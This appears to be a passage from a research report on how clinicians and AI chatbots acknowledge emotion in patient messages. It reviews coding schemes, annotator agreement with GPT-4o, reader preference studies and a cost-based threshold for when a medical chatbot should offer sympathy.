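The best evidence of what the ECCS detects in writing comes from *Defining and Assessing Empathic Communication in Patient Portal Secure Messages*, which Shetty, Gregor and colleagues published in July 2026. They worked at Geisinger, a large Pennsylvania health system whose patients sent about 2.2 million messages to family practice clinics between 2018 and 2023 under the heading "Patient Medical Advice Request".

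Shetty and colleagues grouped these messages by the patient's race and by whether the patient had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, because both might affect how people express themselves. They then sampled at random within each group, taking extra messages from patients who were not white. Those patients wrote about 7% of the eligible messages but 20% of the first 500 sampled. The extra messages probably made little difference to the overall result, because the share of messages with an opportunity was similar for white (53%), Hispanic (51%) and Black (49%) patients.

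Two coders independently read the first 500 messages in batches of 50, revising the definitions after each batch. To check the finished scheme, they both coded another 100 messages and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 for empathic opportunities. Kappa measures agreement after allowing for chance, with 1 as perfect agreement, and Shetty and colleagues had set 0.75 as the minimum. The coders then divided a final 500 messages between them. The kappa of 0.77 means that two trained people could find the same opportunities, but it is not evidence that the patients wanted anyone to respond to their feelings.

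The coders saw an opportunity for empathy in 576 messages, but patients stated an emotion in only 100 of them. Patients described a difficulty in nearly all 576 and reported progress in 85. The difficulties included a relative's death, a lost job, an abnormal test result, a planned operation and a prescription sent to the wrong pharmacy.

The EAF would call for acknowledgment in some of these 476 messages, because its cues include implied distress and personal hardship. But many look like routine requests. The patient who wanted a different skin cream and the patient who asked, "Is there something I'm doing wrong?" both had treatments that were not working, but the first named the replacement they wanted and expressed no doubt about themselves.

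One patient with high cholesterol had read both that eggs were safe and that they were not, and wanted to "make sure". Shetty and colleagues' coders counted this message as an empathic opportunity, but under the EAF it would most likely be a factual question from someone with conflicting sources. The clinician replied only "Order was placed for GI" (gastroenterology), which the coders graded as a denial of the patient's perspective, the lowest level. Sympathy would hardly have improved the reply, because the patient needed to know whether eggs were safe.

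### Whether answering the problem recognises it

Clinicians sent 483 replies to 446 of the 576 messages. Shetty and colleagues graded 328 of these replies (67.9%) as ECCS acknowledgment, meaning that the clinician addressed the patient's statement directly. Often the clinician only answered the patient's question. For example, one patient wrote that a cyst still hurt and asked whether to change the antibiotics or the date for its removal. The clinician asked whether the cyst looked less inflamed and offered to switch to a more tolerable antibiotic if it did not, but said nothing about how the patient felt.

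Only 64 replies (13.2%) expressed what Shetty and colleagues call high empathy. In 63 of them, the clinician confirmed that the patient's difficulty, feeling or progress was legitimate, and in the other, the clinician shared the patient's frustration. Even an apology for a late reply or a wish that the patient get well was enough to qualify. One patient listed a torn meniscus, a fall and a pulled tendon and asked for a new script. The clinician began, "That's a lot going on, so sorry to hear that," and then promised to fax a referral.

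Some of the 87% of replies without sympathy were fine as they were, and 34 of them only told the patient that someone had forwarded the message or that the clinician was away. Patients stated an emotion in 17.3% of the messages with an opportunity, which is not far from the 13.2% figure for sympathetic replies, but we can't tell from these totals whether the sympathetic replies went to those patients.

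Shetty and colleagues gave direct answers credit because patients often described a difficulty and then made a request that followed from it, such as asking for a prescription. In their view, a clinician who dealt with the request had in effect dealt with the difficulty. They add that a direct answer may be enough for a simple request or question.

Studies differ in how they classify replies that give information without acknowledging the emotion. *Concerns voiced by patients and GPs' responses during psychosocial visits* used the VR-CoDES, a scheme that classifies replies mainly by whether they leave the patient room to say more. Under this scheme, a doctor who answers a worried patient with "Headaches are very common" has reduced that room, and the reply is grouped with ignoring the worry and with "Oh don't be silly." *The use of supportive communication when responding to older people's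 emotional distress*, a study of home care, instead had a separate category for replies to the content of a worry. Of 638 replies by nursing staff, 48% gave room to talk about the emotion, 32% addressed the content and 20% ignored the emotion.

| Scheme | How researchers class a reply that only answers the problem |
|---|---|
| ECCS, as Shetty and colleagues adapted it | ECCS acknowledgment, the level below confirmation |
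| VR-CoDES, in the study of GPs | Reduces room for the patient to say more, if it leaves no opening |
| Home-care study | Addresses the content, separate from ignoring the emotion |
| EPITOME, the scheme for peer support | No empathy on any of its three aspects |

The disagreement comes partly from the setting. The GPs' patients had come with psychosocial problems, and an invitation to keep talking could help them more than a fact. Someone who writes to a clinic about an antibiotic may not want to keep talking. The schemes also deal with different kinds of messages. Researchers using the VR-CoDES study replies to patients who hint at or state an unpleasant emotion, whereas most of the replies at Geisinger were to patients who had described a difficulty without naming a feeling.

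A study of HIV care suggests that information can be a caring response even when there is some emotion. aidsmap's *Does your patient living with HIV need advice, empathy, or something different?* describes the study, in which Park and colleagues analysed recorded visits between 342 patients and 41 clinicians. Clinicians who rated themselves higher on concern for others were more likely to give information or advice, with the odds rising about 10% for each extra point on a 28-point scale. They did not talk more about emotions, and their patients voiced fewer worries.

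aidsmap notes two possible explanations for this. The patients may have felt that their worries had been dealt with and didn't need repeating, or they may have wanted something other than advice and given up. We can't tell from the recordings which is right. Clinicians are also poor judges of their own empathy.

In *Examining empathy in medical encounters*, Bylund and Makoul (2005) studied 249 empathic opportunities in 100 clinic visits and found no relation between the intensity of a patient's emotion and the level of empathy in the doctor's reply. If the doctors had chosen direct answers because those were sufficient, the more emotional patients should have received more empathic replies. This is a reason not to assume that doctors save direct answers for patients who need nothing more. Bylund and Makoul called for research on what patients prefer, which researchers cannot learn from a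 coding scheme alone.

A direct answer is best understood as recognising a problem but not a feeling. In the reply about the cyst, the clinician took the patient's pain seriously by offering to do something about it, and the patient had raised nothing else. A generic reply that cysts are often sore would have been true, but it would have given the patient no sign that anyone had considered their case. An informational answer therefore has to be specific to count as any sort of recognition.

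A chatbot may also get less credit for a direct answer than a clinician would. Shetty and colleagues examined 30 messages that had received no direct reply and found that in seven cases the clinician had still acted on the problem, for example by telephoning the patient, refilling a prescription or ordering a test. Such actions show patients that someone has taken them seriously. A chatbot that can only write has to show this through the detail of its answer.

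If the patient has also expressed a feeling, even an excellent informational answer is incomplete. Another Geisinger patient apologised for being "a pain", described months of worsening pain in the right side, asked what the MRI had shown and wrote, "This can't just be the way it is." The clinician told the patient to come in for an appointment. Explaining the MRI would have been a much better reply, and under the ECCS it could have counted as acknowledgment. Under the EAF it would still have been a missed acknowledgment, because it would have dealt only with the scan when the patient was close to despair about living with the pain.

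## How far people and models agree on the judgment

Most of the EAF's cues are matters of judgment, such as whether the patient who asked about the MRI was close to despair. If careful readers often label the same message differently, many messages have no agreed label for a chatbot to learn from. To measure how often labels differ, Randhawa and colleagues had two people and a language model apply the EAF to the same messages, then examined a sample of the disagreements.

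### Who labelled the messages

The hired annotators were two people from Pakistan with good English, a man with a bachelor's degree in computer science and a woman with a master's in linguistics. Neither had clinical training. They practised on 200 messages in three rounds, meeting after each round to clear up misunderstandings. They then worked separately through another 1,296 messages, answering both of the EAF's questions and choosing the cue that best justified each answer.

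Annotators could look up a condition online if they could not tell whether it was serious. If they were unsure whether a message was emotionally significant for the patient, Randhawa and colleagues encouraged them to go with what they felt. Relying on feelings is sensible for someone standing in for a patient, but it also allows each annotator's temperament to influence the labels.

GPT-4o labelled the same messages using a written version of the framework. Because a language model can give a different answer each time, the researchers ran it five times on every message and kept the majority label. The first run matched the majority label for more than 94% of messages. GPT-4o was therefore consistent, but its labels could still be wrong. The paper doesn't report repeat labelling by the two people, so we can't tell how often either would have changed their own answers.

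Randhawa and colleagues deliberately chose annotators without medical training. They argue that because patients will read the replies, the labels should come from people who read as patients would. They cite research in which patients' ratings of doctors' empathy differed from the doctors' own, and Hsu and colleagues' finding that clinicians pass over emotional openings to pursue the diagnosis. But the labels came from two paid graduates, not the patients who wrote the messages, and the researchers acknowledge that two people cannot represent the range of opinion in a population.

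### From raw agreement to kappa

The two people gave the same answer on emotional reactions for 981 of the 1,296 messages, or 75.7%. Some of this agreement could be chance, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement by an amount that depends on how often each person says yes.

The computer scientist said yes to 45.1% of the messages and the linguist to 57.6%. If both had handed out their answers at random in those proportions, they would both have said yes to 26.0% of messages (0.451 × 0.576) and both have said no to 23.3% (0.549 × 0.424). Chance agreement is the sum of the two, 49.3%. Kappa is the improvement on chance divided by the largest improvement possible:

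κ = (0.757 − 0.493) / (1 − 0.493) = 0.52

The two people's agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. On interpretations, they agreed on 898 messages (69.3%), compared with 48.4% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.40.

Both figures count as moderate agreement by the usual convention. Randhawa and colleagues consider them typical of empathy research and compare them with results from *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025). In that study, three communication experts graded the replies in 200 conversations under four schemes, and their average kappa ranged from 0.41 to 0.60 across the schemes.

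The comparison slightly favours the EAF. The experts had little or no training in the schemes, whereas the EAF's labellers had practised together on 200 messages. Kumar and colleagues regard the experts' agreement as a lower limit on what experts could reach with structured coding. The experts were also grading replies, and their kappa was weighted to give partial credit for near misses.

The coders at Geisinger agreed more closely on patients' messages, though they were answering a different question. Their agreement was 0.77 for empathic opportunities and 0.91 for grading the clinicians' replies. Their task was probably easier because they counted difficulties even without distress, and the written rules they had refined may also have helped.

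When the experts in Kumar and colleagues' study graded replies under EPITOME, the median kappa between pairs of experts was 0.53 for emotional reactions and 0.29 for interpretations, which show understanding. Interpretations seem harder to agree on than emotional reactions, both when judging whether a message calls for one and when judging whether a reply contains one.

The two people in Pakistan disagreed mostly in one direction, which kappa doesn't show. The published totals imply that they split on emotional reactions in 315 messages, and that the linguist said yes in 238 of them. On interpretations, she said yes in 316 of the 398 splits. If they had disagreed only because the messages were borderline, each person should have said yes in about half of the splits. Much of the disagreement therefore looks like a difference in threshold, with the linguist needing less evidence to decide that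 a message called for acknowledgment.

Fatigue is unlikely to explain the labellers' disagreements. Randhawa and colleagues tracked the differences between each pair of labellers over successive stretches of 32 messages and found only a few brief shifts and no lasting drift.

### What the model's higher scores cover

On the 820 messages where the two people had already agreed about both questions, GPT-4o's agreement with them had a kappa of 0.61 for emotional reactions and 0.66 for interpretations. These figures make GPT-4o appear to agree with people better than they agree with each other, but the paper reports lower figures for all 1,296 messages.

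| Who is compared | Messages | Emotional reactions | Interpretations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two people | 1,296 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o and the people, where they agreed on both questions | 820 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o and the computer scientist | 1,296 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o and the linguist | 1,296 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

When two people disagree about a message, GPT-4o has to disagree with one of them, and it would be unfair to count that as a mistake. This is a good reason to look separately at the 820 messages on which both people agreed. But doing so leaves out 476 messages, 37% of the total, on which careful readers disagree about whether acknowledgment is called for. A chatbot in use would have to answer those too. So 0.61 and 0.66 measure how well GPT-4o handles the clearer cases.

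Combining the full figures shows that all three gave the same label to 771 messages for emotional reactions and 740 for interpretations, a little under 60% in each case.

When the two people disagreed about emotional reactions, GPT-4o agreed with the linguist 169 times and with the computer scientist 146 times. When they disagreed about interpretations, it agreed with the computer scientist in 248 of 398 cases, and over the whole set it agreed with him more closely than the linguist did.

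### The cues that divided them

The cues each labeller recorded give some idea of where the disagreements came from. The table shows how often each labeller applied some of the EAF's cues, as a share of the 1,296 messages.

| Cue | Computer scientist | Linguist | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for a close relation | 19.0% | 20.6% | 21.4% |
| Severe negative emotion | 16.1% | 10.2% | 13.7% |
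| Distress inferred from tone or description | 9.3% | 15.2% | 59.4% |
| Serious symptoms | 0.7% | 11.6% | 27.5% |
| Distressing uncertainty | 17.1% | 40.8% | 42.9% |
| Symptoms that burden daily life | 3.4% | 2.8% | 29.5% |
| Personal circumstances | 1.2% | 3.7% | 23.8% |

All three used the cue for a close relation about equally often. A message that meets this cue mentions a son or a wife, so the reader can point to a specific word. How often they used the cues for implied distress and distressing uncertainty differed far more, and there the reader has to infer something the patient did not write. Kumar and colleagues found a similar pattern in replies. Their experts agreed well on whether a reply asked about the other person's experience (0.76) or gave practical advice (0.77), both of which are visible in the text.

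The two people disagreed about distressing uncertainty on more messages than any other cue in the table. Their disagreement was most one-sided for serious symptoms, which the computer scientist chose for 9 messages and the linguist for 150. The computer scientist may have missed how serious some conditions were, or thought that a frightening symptom described calmly did not call for sympathy. He may also have noticed the symptoms but recorded another cue, since each person gave only one per question.

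Which cue against acknowledgment an annotator chose had no effect on the label. The linguist was the one who used the hypothetical category, for 95 messages when judging emotional reactions and 84 when judging interpretations. When judging emotional reactions, the computer scientist classed 412 messages as purely factual, while the linguist classed 38 that way.

GPT-4o listed every cue it judged applicable, averaging 1.6 per message for emotional reactions and 2.0 for interpretations. A person who read "I'm terrified" would normally record only severe emotion, but GPT-4o could also record implied distress. The 59.4% for implied distress in GPT-4o's column therefore exaggerates how much its judgments differed from people's.

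The final yes-or-no labels allow a fairer comparison. The published agreement figures imply that GPT-4o labeled about 73% of messages as calling for an emotional reaction (expressing warmth), compared with 45% for the computer scientist and 58% for the linguist. It labeled about 54% as calling for an interpretation (expressing understanding), between the computer scientist's 43% and the linguist's 61%.

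GPT-4o's long lists of cues may also make its reasons look closer to the people's than they were. Randhawa and colleagues report that when the model agreed with the people on a label, it 
usually listed the cue a person had chosen, with a match rate above 80% for most cues. For symptoms that burden daily life, it did so in all 49 cases. But GPT-4o applied that cue to 382 messages, about nine times as many as either person did, so it was unlikely to miss many of the messages where they had chosen it.

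### Who was right when they disagreed

Randhawa and colleagues checked whether mistakes explained the disagreements over some of the messages. The first author reread 50 contested messages chosen at random, half involving implied distress and half involving distressing uncertainty. A reader could reasonably take more than half of them either as implying distress or as requesting facts. In one message about pain and the menstrual cycle, the linguist saw distressing uncertainty, while the computer scientist saw a factual question about a diagnosis.

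Serious symptoms gave clearer results. There were 100 messages for which GPT-4o called for an emotional reaction because of serious symptoms and both people said none was needed. The researchers reviewed 25 of these:

| Verdict on GPT-4o's label | Share of the 25 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right, because the condition was chronic or life-threatening | 40% | Complications after a liver transplant |
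| Debatable | 16% | A long-lasting low fever after kidney stones |
| Overreaching, because the symptom was vivid but not serious | 44% | Numb lips after dental problems |

Both people had said no to these 25 messages, but for ten of them (40%) the agreed label was wrong by the framework's own definition. This matters because their agreement was supposed to mark the cases with a dependable answer, and Randhawa and colleagues also used agreed labels to train and test smaller classifiers. The sample is too small to show how common these errors are, since sampling error alone means the true share among the 100 could be anywhere from about a quarter to three-fifths.

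GPT-4o did worse at judging hardship. The researchers read 25 disputed messages in which the model had found that symptoms burdened the patient's daily life, and all 20 in which it had found difficult personal circumstances. In 20 to 25% of them, the model had detected distress that people missed. In the rest, it had mostly treated physical discomfort as emotional distress. A chatbot that made this mistake would express sympathy for emotional hardship when a patient reported a sore knee.

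The framework's own designers decided who was right, which weakens the reviews. The review of serious symptoms also covers only messages that GPT-4o marked yes and the people marked no. It leaves out cases where a patient needed some warmth but GPT-4o marked no, and cases where all three made the same mistake.

### Competing explanations

Some of the disagreement reflects real ambiguity, as the review of implied distress suggests. Some also comes from gaps in medical knowledge, since knowing more would have helped the two people recognise the risks after a liver transplant. But neither had medical training, so a lack of it does not explain why one found serious symptoms in 150 messages and the other in nine.

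Randhawa and colleagues also suggest a cultural explanation. They argue that GPT-4o labelled minor inconveniences as worthy of empathy, where their South Asian labellers did not, because it learned mostly from Western text. This is plausible, since people in different countries may differ in how much discomfort they expect a doctor to acknowledge. It remains a hypothesis, because the study had no Western labellers and no model trained mainly on South Asian text. Any difference between GPT-4o and the two labellers could also come from how language models process text or how the researchers asked the question.

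The results don't fit the cultural explanation very neatly. The linguist, who comes from the same country as the computer scientist, called for an interpretation more often than GPT-4o did. On serious symptoms, the linguist was closer, in relative terms, to the model than to the computer scientist. Gender, training and temperament could each explain the gap between the two people, but comparing one man with one woman can't separate these factors.

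Some evidence from outside medicine suggests that a reader's background affects how well they recognize a writer's emotions. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 social media users in the United States to submit their own posts and label the emotions in them. Other people then tried to name those emotions. Averaged across emotion types, readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race identified 29% of the emotions the writer had reported, while readers who differed on at least two of these traits identified 24%. This advantage is small, and the study did not compare readers by country.

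A more mundane explanation is that the people and GPT-4o had different instructions. The researchers added distress to some of GPT-4o's examples of uncertainty. Its version of the question about the wife began with "I feel lost." Another example, which people read as "I'm not sure if this treatment is really working for me," continued in GPT-4o's version with "and it's making me anxious." GPT-4o's definition also required the distress to be "significant".

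These changes should have made GPT-4o less likely to find distressing uncertainty, yet it found it slightly more often than the linguist did and two and a half times as often as the computer scientist. The stricter wording therefore can't explain why the model found distress so often, and it may have hidden part of that tendency. It might help explain why GPT-4o called for fewer interpretations than the linguist. It also makes the cultural explanation harder to judge, since a Western habit of expecting sympathy could have had the opposite effect.

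For emotional reactions, some of the examples given to GPT-4o were shorter than those given to people and may have set a looser standard. The people's example of serious symptoms described months of numbness and weakness in the limbs and ended by asking about multiple sclerosis. GPT-4o's version left out the question, implying that the symptoms alone were enough to call for an emotional reaction. That could have made the model more likely to react to vivid symptoms such as numb lips, although nobody has tested this.

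The format of the task may matter more than any example. Randhawa and colleagues told people to consider the general definition first and then look for a matching cue. They told GPT-4o to list every matching cue, and its yes or no followed from that list. Someone who goes through a list of possible reasons for sympathy is likely to find one. The researchers acknowledge that the different procedures make the disagreements harder to compare, and recommend using the same procedure for people and models. This would take little effort and should come before any conclusion about culture.

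### Whether patients or clinicians would judge better

The labels record what readers thought a patient needed, and readers are often wrong about what a writer feels. In the social media study, Li, Zhou and colleagues compared the readers' majority labels with the writers' own. Kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. Agreement was close when the writer used a word like "happy" and poor when the text held few clues. Some writers also labelled a post neutral although it contained emotional language.

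Five language models, including GPT-4o, did better than the human readers on most emotions. They identified 50% of the emotions that the posts' authors had reported. Their guesses were correct 38% of the time, about as often as those of readers who resembled the author. So a model that identifies more emotion than people do may sometimes be right about emotions they miss, although most of the emotions the models named were not ones the author had chosen. The posts were not medical, and more than half included images, so the result may not carry over to a message about a blood test.

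Kumar and colleagues provide modest evidence in favour of lay labellers. For some of their conversations, they had ratings from the people who had asked for support. On six measures of how well a reply had made those people feel understood or cared for, untrained online workers matched their ratings better than the experts did, though still weakly (median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11). Kumar and colleagues warn that the workers may have matched better only because they and the support-seekers both gave inflated ratings.

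Clinicians would probably judge the cue for serious symptoms better than the two people did, because the mistakes there were medical. There is less reason to expect clinicians to reliably identify who is distressed. *How successful are oncologists in identifying patient distress* (Sollner et al., 2001) compared oncologists' estimates with patients' answers to a questionnaire on anxiety and depression and found agreement only slightly better than chance (kappa = 0.10).

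The oncologists noticed severe distress in only 11 of the 30 patients who reported it, and about two-thirds of the patients they rated as severely distressed had not reported it. The totals were still close, because the oncologists rated 15.7% of patients as severely distressed and 13.5% were by their own answers. The French oncologists in Gouveia and colleagues' study did somewhat better, recognising 64.3% of the distressed patients and correctly ruling out distress in 64.7% of the others, compared with the 50% on both that tossing a coin would give. These doctors had met their patients, whereas a labeller has only the message.

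Nobody appears to have repeated the EAF study with a 2026 model, with clinicians, or with patients judging their own messages. Its results for models rest on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models may label messages differently. The most informative repeat would be to ask patients, as they send a message, whether they want the reply to acknowledge how they feel. Being asked might change what some of them want, but their answers would be the first labels in this research from the people who will read the replies.

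## What to do when the message is unclear

Developers need a default for messages on which readers disagree about offering sympathy, because a chatbot has to answer those too. The two people who applied the EAF both called for an emotional reaction to about 39% of the 1,296 messages, and at least one of them did for about 63%. The default would therefore decide whether the chatbot offers sympathy in about a quarter of its replies. Messages to clinics probably include many doubtful cases too, since Geisinger's patients seldom stated an emotion outright.

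### When a doubtful acknowledgment is worth adding

Let p be the probability that a message calls for acknowledgment. One rough estimate of p is the share of careful readers who would say it does. Let m be the harm from a missed acknowledgment and u the harm from an unneeded one.

If the chatbot acknowledges the patient's feelings, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × u. If it only informs, the expected cost is p × m. Acknowledging is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × u is less than p × m, which rearranges to:

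p > u / (u + m)

Suppose a missed acknowledgment is three times as bad as an unneeded one. The chatbot should then acknowledge feelings when the chance that a message calls for it is above 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%. If 100 messages each have a 40% chance, acknowledging feelings in all of them produces about 60 unneeded acknowledgments, or 60 units of harm. Giving only information produces about 40 missed acknowledgments at three units each, or 120 units. If the chance is 20%, the totals are about 80 and 60 units, so the chatbot should give only information.

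When two readers disagree about a message, p is around a half, so the rule depends mainly on which error is worse. Nobody has measured well how bad each error is, and the factor of three is only an illustration.

The rule also assumes that an acknowledgment fully makes up for the miss it prevents. A frightened patient who gets a stock phrase may feel only slightly better. If the acknowledgment removes only a fraction r of the cost of a miss, the threshold rises to u / (u + r × m):

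| Cost of a missed acknowledgment, compared with an unneeded one | Threshold if the words fully make up for the miss | Threshold if they make up for half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Half as bad | 67% | 80% |
| Equally bad | 50% | 67% |
| Three times as bad | 25% | 40% |
| Nine times as bad | 10% | 18% |

Poor wording is therefore a reason to acknowledge less often, even if missed acknowledgments matter a great deal.

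Interpretations also need a higher threshold than emotional reactions, because a wrong guess about what the patient feels does more harm than a few unneeded kind words. An unclear message can justify "I'm sorry you've had this for so long" but not "You must be exhausted." The rule does not account for the harm from any loss of medical accuracy in a warmer model.

### Readers prefer the warmer replies

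The usual argument for acknowledging emotions freely is that people like it. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) took 65 patient questions from a Reddit forum where physicians answer medical questions, and paired each with a physician's reply and a ChatGPT reply from a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues. They showed each of 1,454 adults in the United States one question and one reply, and asked them to imagine being the patient. They told some readers that a physician had written the reply and others that a chatbot had, regardless of who really wrote it.

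Readers rated the empathy of the reply from 1 to 5. The averages were:

| Who wrote the reply | Readers told "chatbot" | Readers told "physician" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| Physician | 2.33 | 2.58 |

ChatGPT's replies scored about one point higher under either label. Believing a physician had written the reply added at most about a third of a point. Ratings of quality, trust, and how much readers liked the reply followed the same pattern.

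This is good evidence that readers preferred ChatGPT's replies as a whole, but much weaker evidence that they wanted more acknowledgment of emotions, because ratings of whole replies mix empathy with length and structure. Ruben and colleagues had research assistants code what the replies contained, without telling them who had written each one. They found more validation of feelings in ChatGPT's replies, by 0.79 standard deviations, but larger differences in its favour for attentive, personalised language (1.57) and clear structure (1.38). The largest difference was that the physicians' replies seemed more rushed (1.82). A reader who gives a reply four out of five for empathy may be responding to the care that seems to have gone into it.

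One of the questions came from a 28-year-old who was "freaking out" about a possible narrowing of the aorta, after reading that people who go untreated live to 35 on average. The physician and ChatGPT both began by saying they were sorry, so the presence or absence of sympathy doesn't explain why readers preferred one reply to the other.

Ruben and colleagues also tested which features were associated with higher empathy ratings. For both ChatGPT and the physicians, one group of features predicted higher ratings: validation, reassurance, attentive listening, praise for seeking help and others. Acknowledgment therefore probably contributes to the ratings, but its separate contribution is unknown because it was grouped with other features.

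Reply length complicates compassion ratings in similar studies. For *Empathy AI in healthcare*, Muthukumar (2025) asked 30 people to rate the compassion of replies to nine scenarios. The replies Muthukumar collected from ChatGPT and Claude in January 2024 averaged 4.1 out of 5, while healthcare professionals' replies averaged 2.6. Longer replies typically scored higher, whoever wrote them. A developer guided by such ratings might add sympathy when readers mainly wanted a fuller answer.

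The larger problem with using Ruben and colleagues' study to choose a default is that they did not sort the 65 questions by whether each called for acknowledgment. Sympathy could have pleased readers when the message was frightened and irritated them when it was plain, and ChatGPT could still have done better on average. The physicians were also anonymous volunteers writing to strangers, so their replies may not represent how doctors write to their own patients, as Ruben and colleagues point out.

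### A recommendation of empathy in all contexts

Jafarnia, Haff and colleagues (2026) go further than most in *Quality, Empathy, and Readability of AI Chatbot Responses to the Survivorship Needs*. They list "Provides empathy in all contexts" as a best practice for chatbots and overlooking unspoken emotional needs as a pitfall.

The researchers wrote five questions, one for each of the unmet needs that patients on treatment reported most often in a survey of adolescents and young adults with melanoma. They put the questions to ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini between April and August 2025 and collected 75 replies. In each question, the writer reported having metastatic melanoma and receiving treatment. The writer expressed worry in only one question, which was about the cancer spreading. The others were about what happens after treatment, hormones, genetics and long-term side effects.

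Two medical students rated the replies' empathy on a ten-point scale. ChatGPT averaged 7.5 for emotional responsiveness on the question that mentioned worry and 3.7 on the one about hormones. Jafarnia and colleagues conclude that the chatbots generally failed to infer distress that the patient had not stated.

The same drop could also reflect good judgment. Someone who asks about hormones may want only information, and four of the five needs in the survey were informational. The researchers wrote the questions themselves, so the chatbots could not have missed a real patient's hidden distress. They also drew their best practices from replies with high empathy scores. Replies don't lose points on an empathy scale for unneeded sympathy, so this method was bound to favour more sympathy.

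The scores may be unreliable because Jafarnia and colleagues did not calculate how well the two students agreed. The published empathy averages and standard deviations for Copilot and Gemini are also identical to two decimal places on four of the five questions, which looks like a copying error.

Their advice is still reasonable for the patients they had in mind. A young person on treatment for metastatic cancer has a life-threatening illness, which under the EAF would usually favour an emotional reaction even if the patient asks calmly. A missed acknowledgment may also hurt such a patient more than it would most people. But this doesn't mean a chatbot should sympathise with someone asking about Tylenol.

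### Sympathy that patients dislike

Some people with cancer say that sympathy from a stranger can feel worse than none. *Digital clinical empathy in a live chat* (Luetke Lanfer, Reifegerste and colleagues, 2024) describes focus groups held to help Germany's Cancer Information Service prepare a chat service in which physicians, not software, would answer questions about familial cancer. Of the 42 potential users who took part, 31 had had cancer or carried a genetic risk of it.

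Many participants wanted physicians to avoid empty phrases. One 32-year-old woman with cancer said that "I am sorry for you and your family" would "rather trigger" her, because she already got enough compassion from people close to her. Another woman objected to people saying they can imagine how difficult her situation is, since hardly anyone can. In this report's terms, the first statement is an emotional reaction and the second is an interpretation.

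Acknowledging a patient's fear can also make it worse. A 28-year-old man said that if he wrote because he feared that his cancer had come back, and the reply confirmed that he was right to be worried, his thoughts would "start spinning". "It's understandable that you're worried" is supposed to mean that the feeling is normal, but a frightened reader can take it to mean that the danger is real.

But others felt taken seriously when someone recognised their worries. "Sometimes it's just nice if somebody sees and acknowledges this," said a 32-year-old woman, who may have been the same one who disliked being told "sorry". Luetke Lanfer and colleagues recommend acknowledging users' emotions and avoiding formulaic replies. Their study is therefore better evidence against stock sympathy than against acknowledgment, and it is weak evidence of how often either reaction occurs. Participants were imagining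 a chat with a physician, and they might be more annoyed if a chatbot claimed to imagine their situation.

Seitz (2024) tested that possibility in *Artificial empathy in healthcare chatbots*. In two experiments, a healthcare chatbot replied without empathy, said it shared the patient's feelings, said it felt sympathy for the patient, or offered practical help in an empathic way. All three kinds of empathy made the chatbot seem warmer, which raised trust and willingness to use it. But claiming to share the patient's feelings or to feel sympathy also made the chatbot seem less authentic, which offset some of the gain. This loss of authenticity did not appear in a third experiment, where the exchange was between two humans.

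In the threshold rule, a loss of authenticity lowers r, because the words make up for less of the miss. It may also raise u, because a patient who needed no sympathy has received some that seems fake. Both changes raise the threshold. Seitz did not expect the same penalty for practical help, because the chatbot makes no claim to have feelings when it offers it. In doubtful cases, help that fits the patient's circumstances is therefore a safer way to show attention than a statement about emotions.

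### Complaints about assumed emotions

Users of general chatbots have complained about unwanted sympathy too. In its March 2026 announcement *GPT‑5.3 Instant*, OpenAI said its earlier model GPT-5.2 Instant could come across as overbearing or make "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". It said GPT-5.3 Instant cut back on phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath."

OpenAI's example was about dating, not health. A user asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, and GPT-5.2 Instant began by telling them they weren't broken, though they hadn't said they felt broken. OpenAI called the sentence unnecessary and unhelpful. The newer model dropped it but still told the user in a heading that they might not be the problem.

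OpenAI published no figures on how often either model assumed an emotion, or on whether users were happier after the change. Someone asking about a lump may also have more reason to be afraid than someone asking about dating. Still, the announcement shows that unneeded acknowledgments bothered enough users for a large developer to change its most-used model. An unneeded interpretation such as "you're not broken" may also suggest a worry that the user didn't have.

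*SENSE-7* (2025), a study of how people perceive empathy in longer conversations with AI, found that participants disliked getting a kind of reply they had not asked for, such as advice when they wanted only facts. More of them favoured an appropriate response than favoured emotional understanding. As one put it, "answering a question incorrectly but with emotion isn't helpful." That would be true even for a terrified patient. It is a reason to get the medical answer right first, but it doesn't settle whether a correct answer should also include a kind sentence.

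### What chatbots did by default in 2025

Knowing how chatbots already respond to patients helps in choosing a default. In *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, Burns, Bice and colleagues (2026) put 100 patient questions from iCliniq to ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) and Gemini 2.0 Flash in May 2025, without special instructions. The questions included ten from each of ten specialties, among them oncology, psychiatry and dermatology. Two of the researchers labelled each sentence of the replies as neutral or as expressing one of six emotions, and ranked the three most common labels in each reply.

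Most sentences from ChatGPT, Gemini and the physicians were neutral. But compassion came second or third in all 100 of ChatGPT's replies, compared with 82 of Gemini's and 74 of the physicians'. Burns and colleagues describe a formula in which the chatbots opened with an emotional statement about the person's situation and closed with a summary and another emotional appeal.

If the questions resembled those in the EAF study, which also drew on iCliniq, a chatbot that offered an emotional reaction every time would be adding unneeded acknowledgments to roughly half of its replies, by the two human labellers' standards.

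That estimate is probably too high, because Burns and colleagues defined compassion broadly. Their definition included offers of help, such as finding a nearby clinic, and statements like "Let's break down the problems and discuss potential solutions." Some of ChatGPT's 100 replies may have been no more emotional than that. The physicians' expressions of compassion were often just as slight, such as "I hope this helps." Even so, compassion in every reply suggests that ChatGPT wasn't judging each message separately.

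The chatbots also wrote much longer replies, averaging 889 words for Gemini and 477 for ChatGPT, compared with 194 for the physicians. Cutting an opening sentence of sympathy from an 889-word reply would hardly help a patient who wanted a quick answer.

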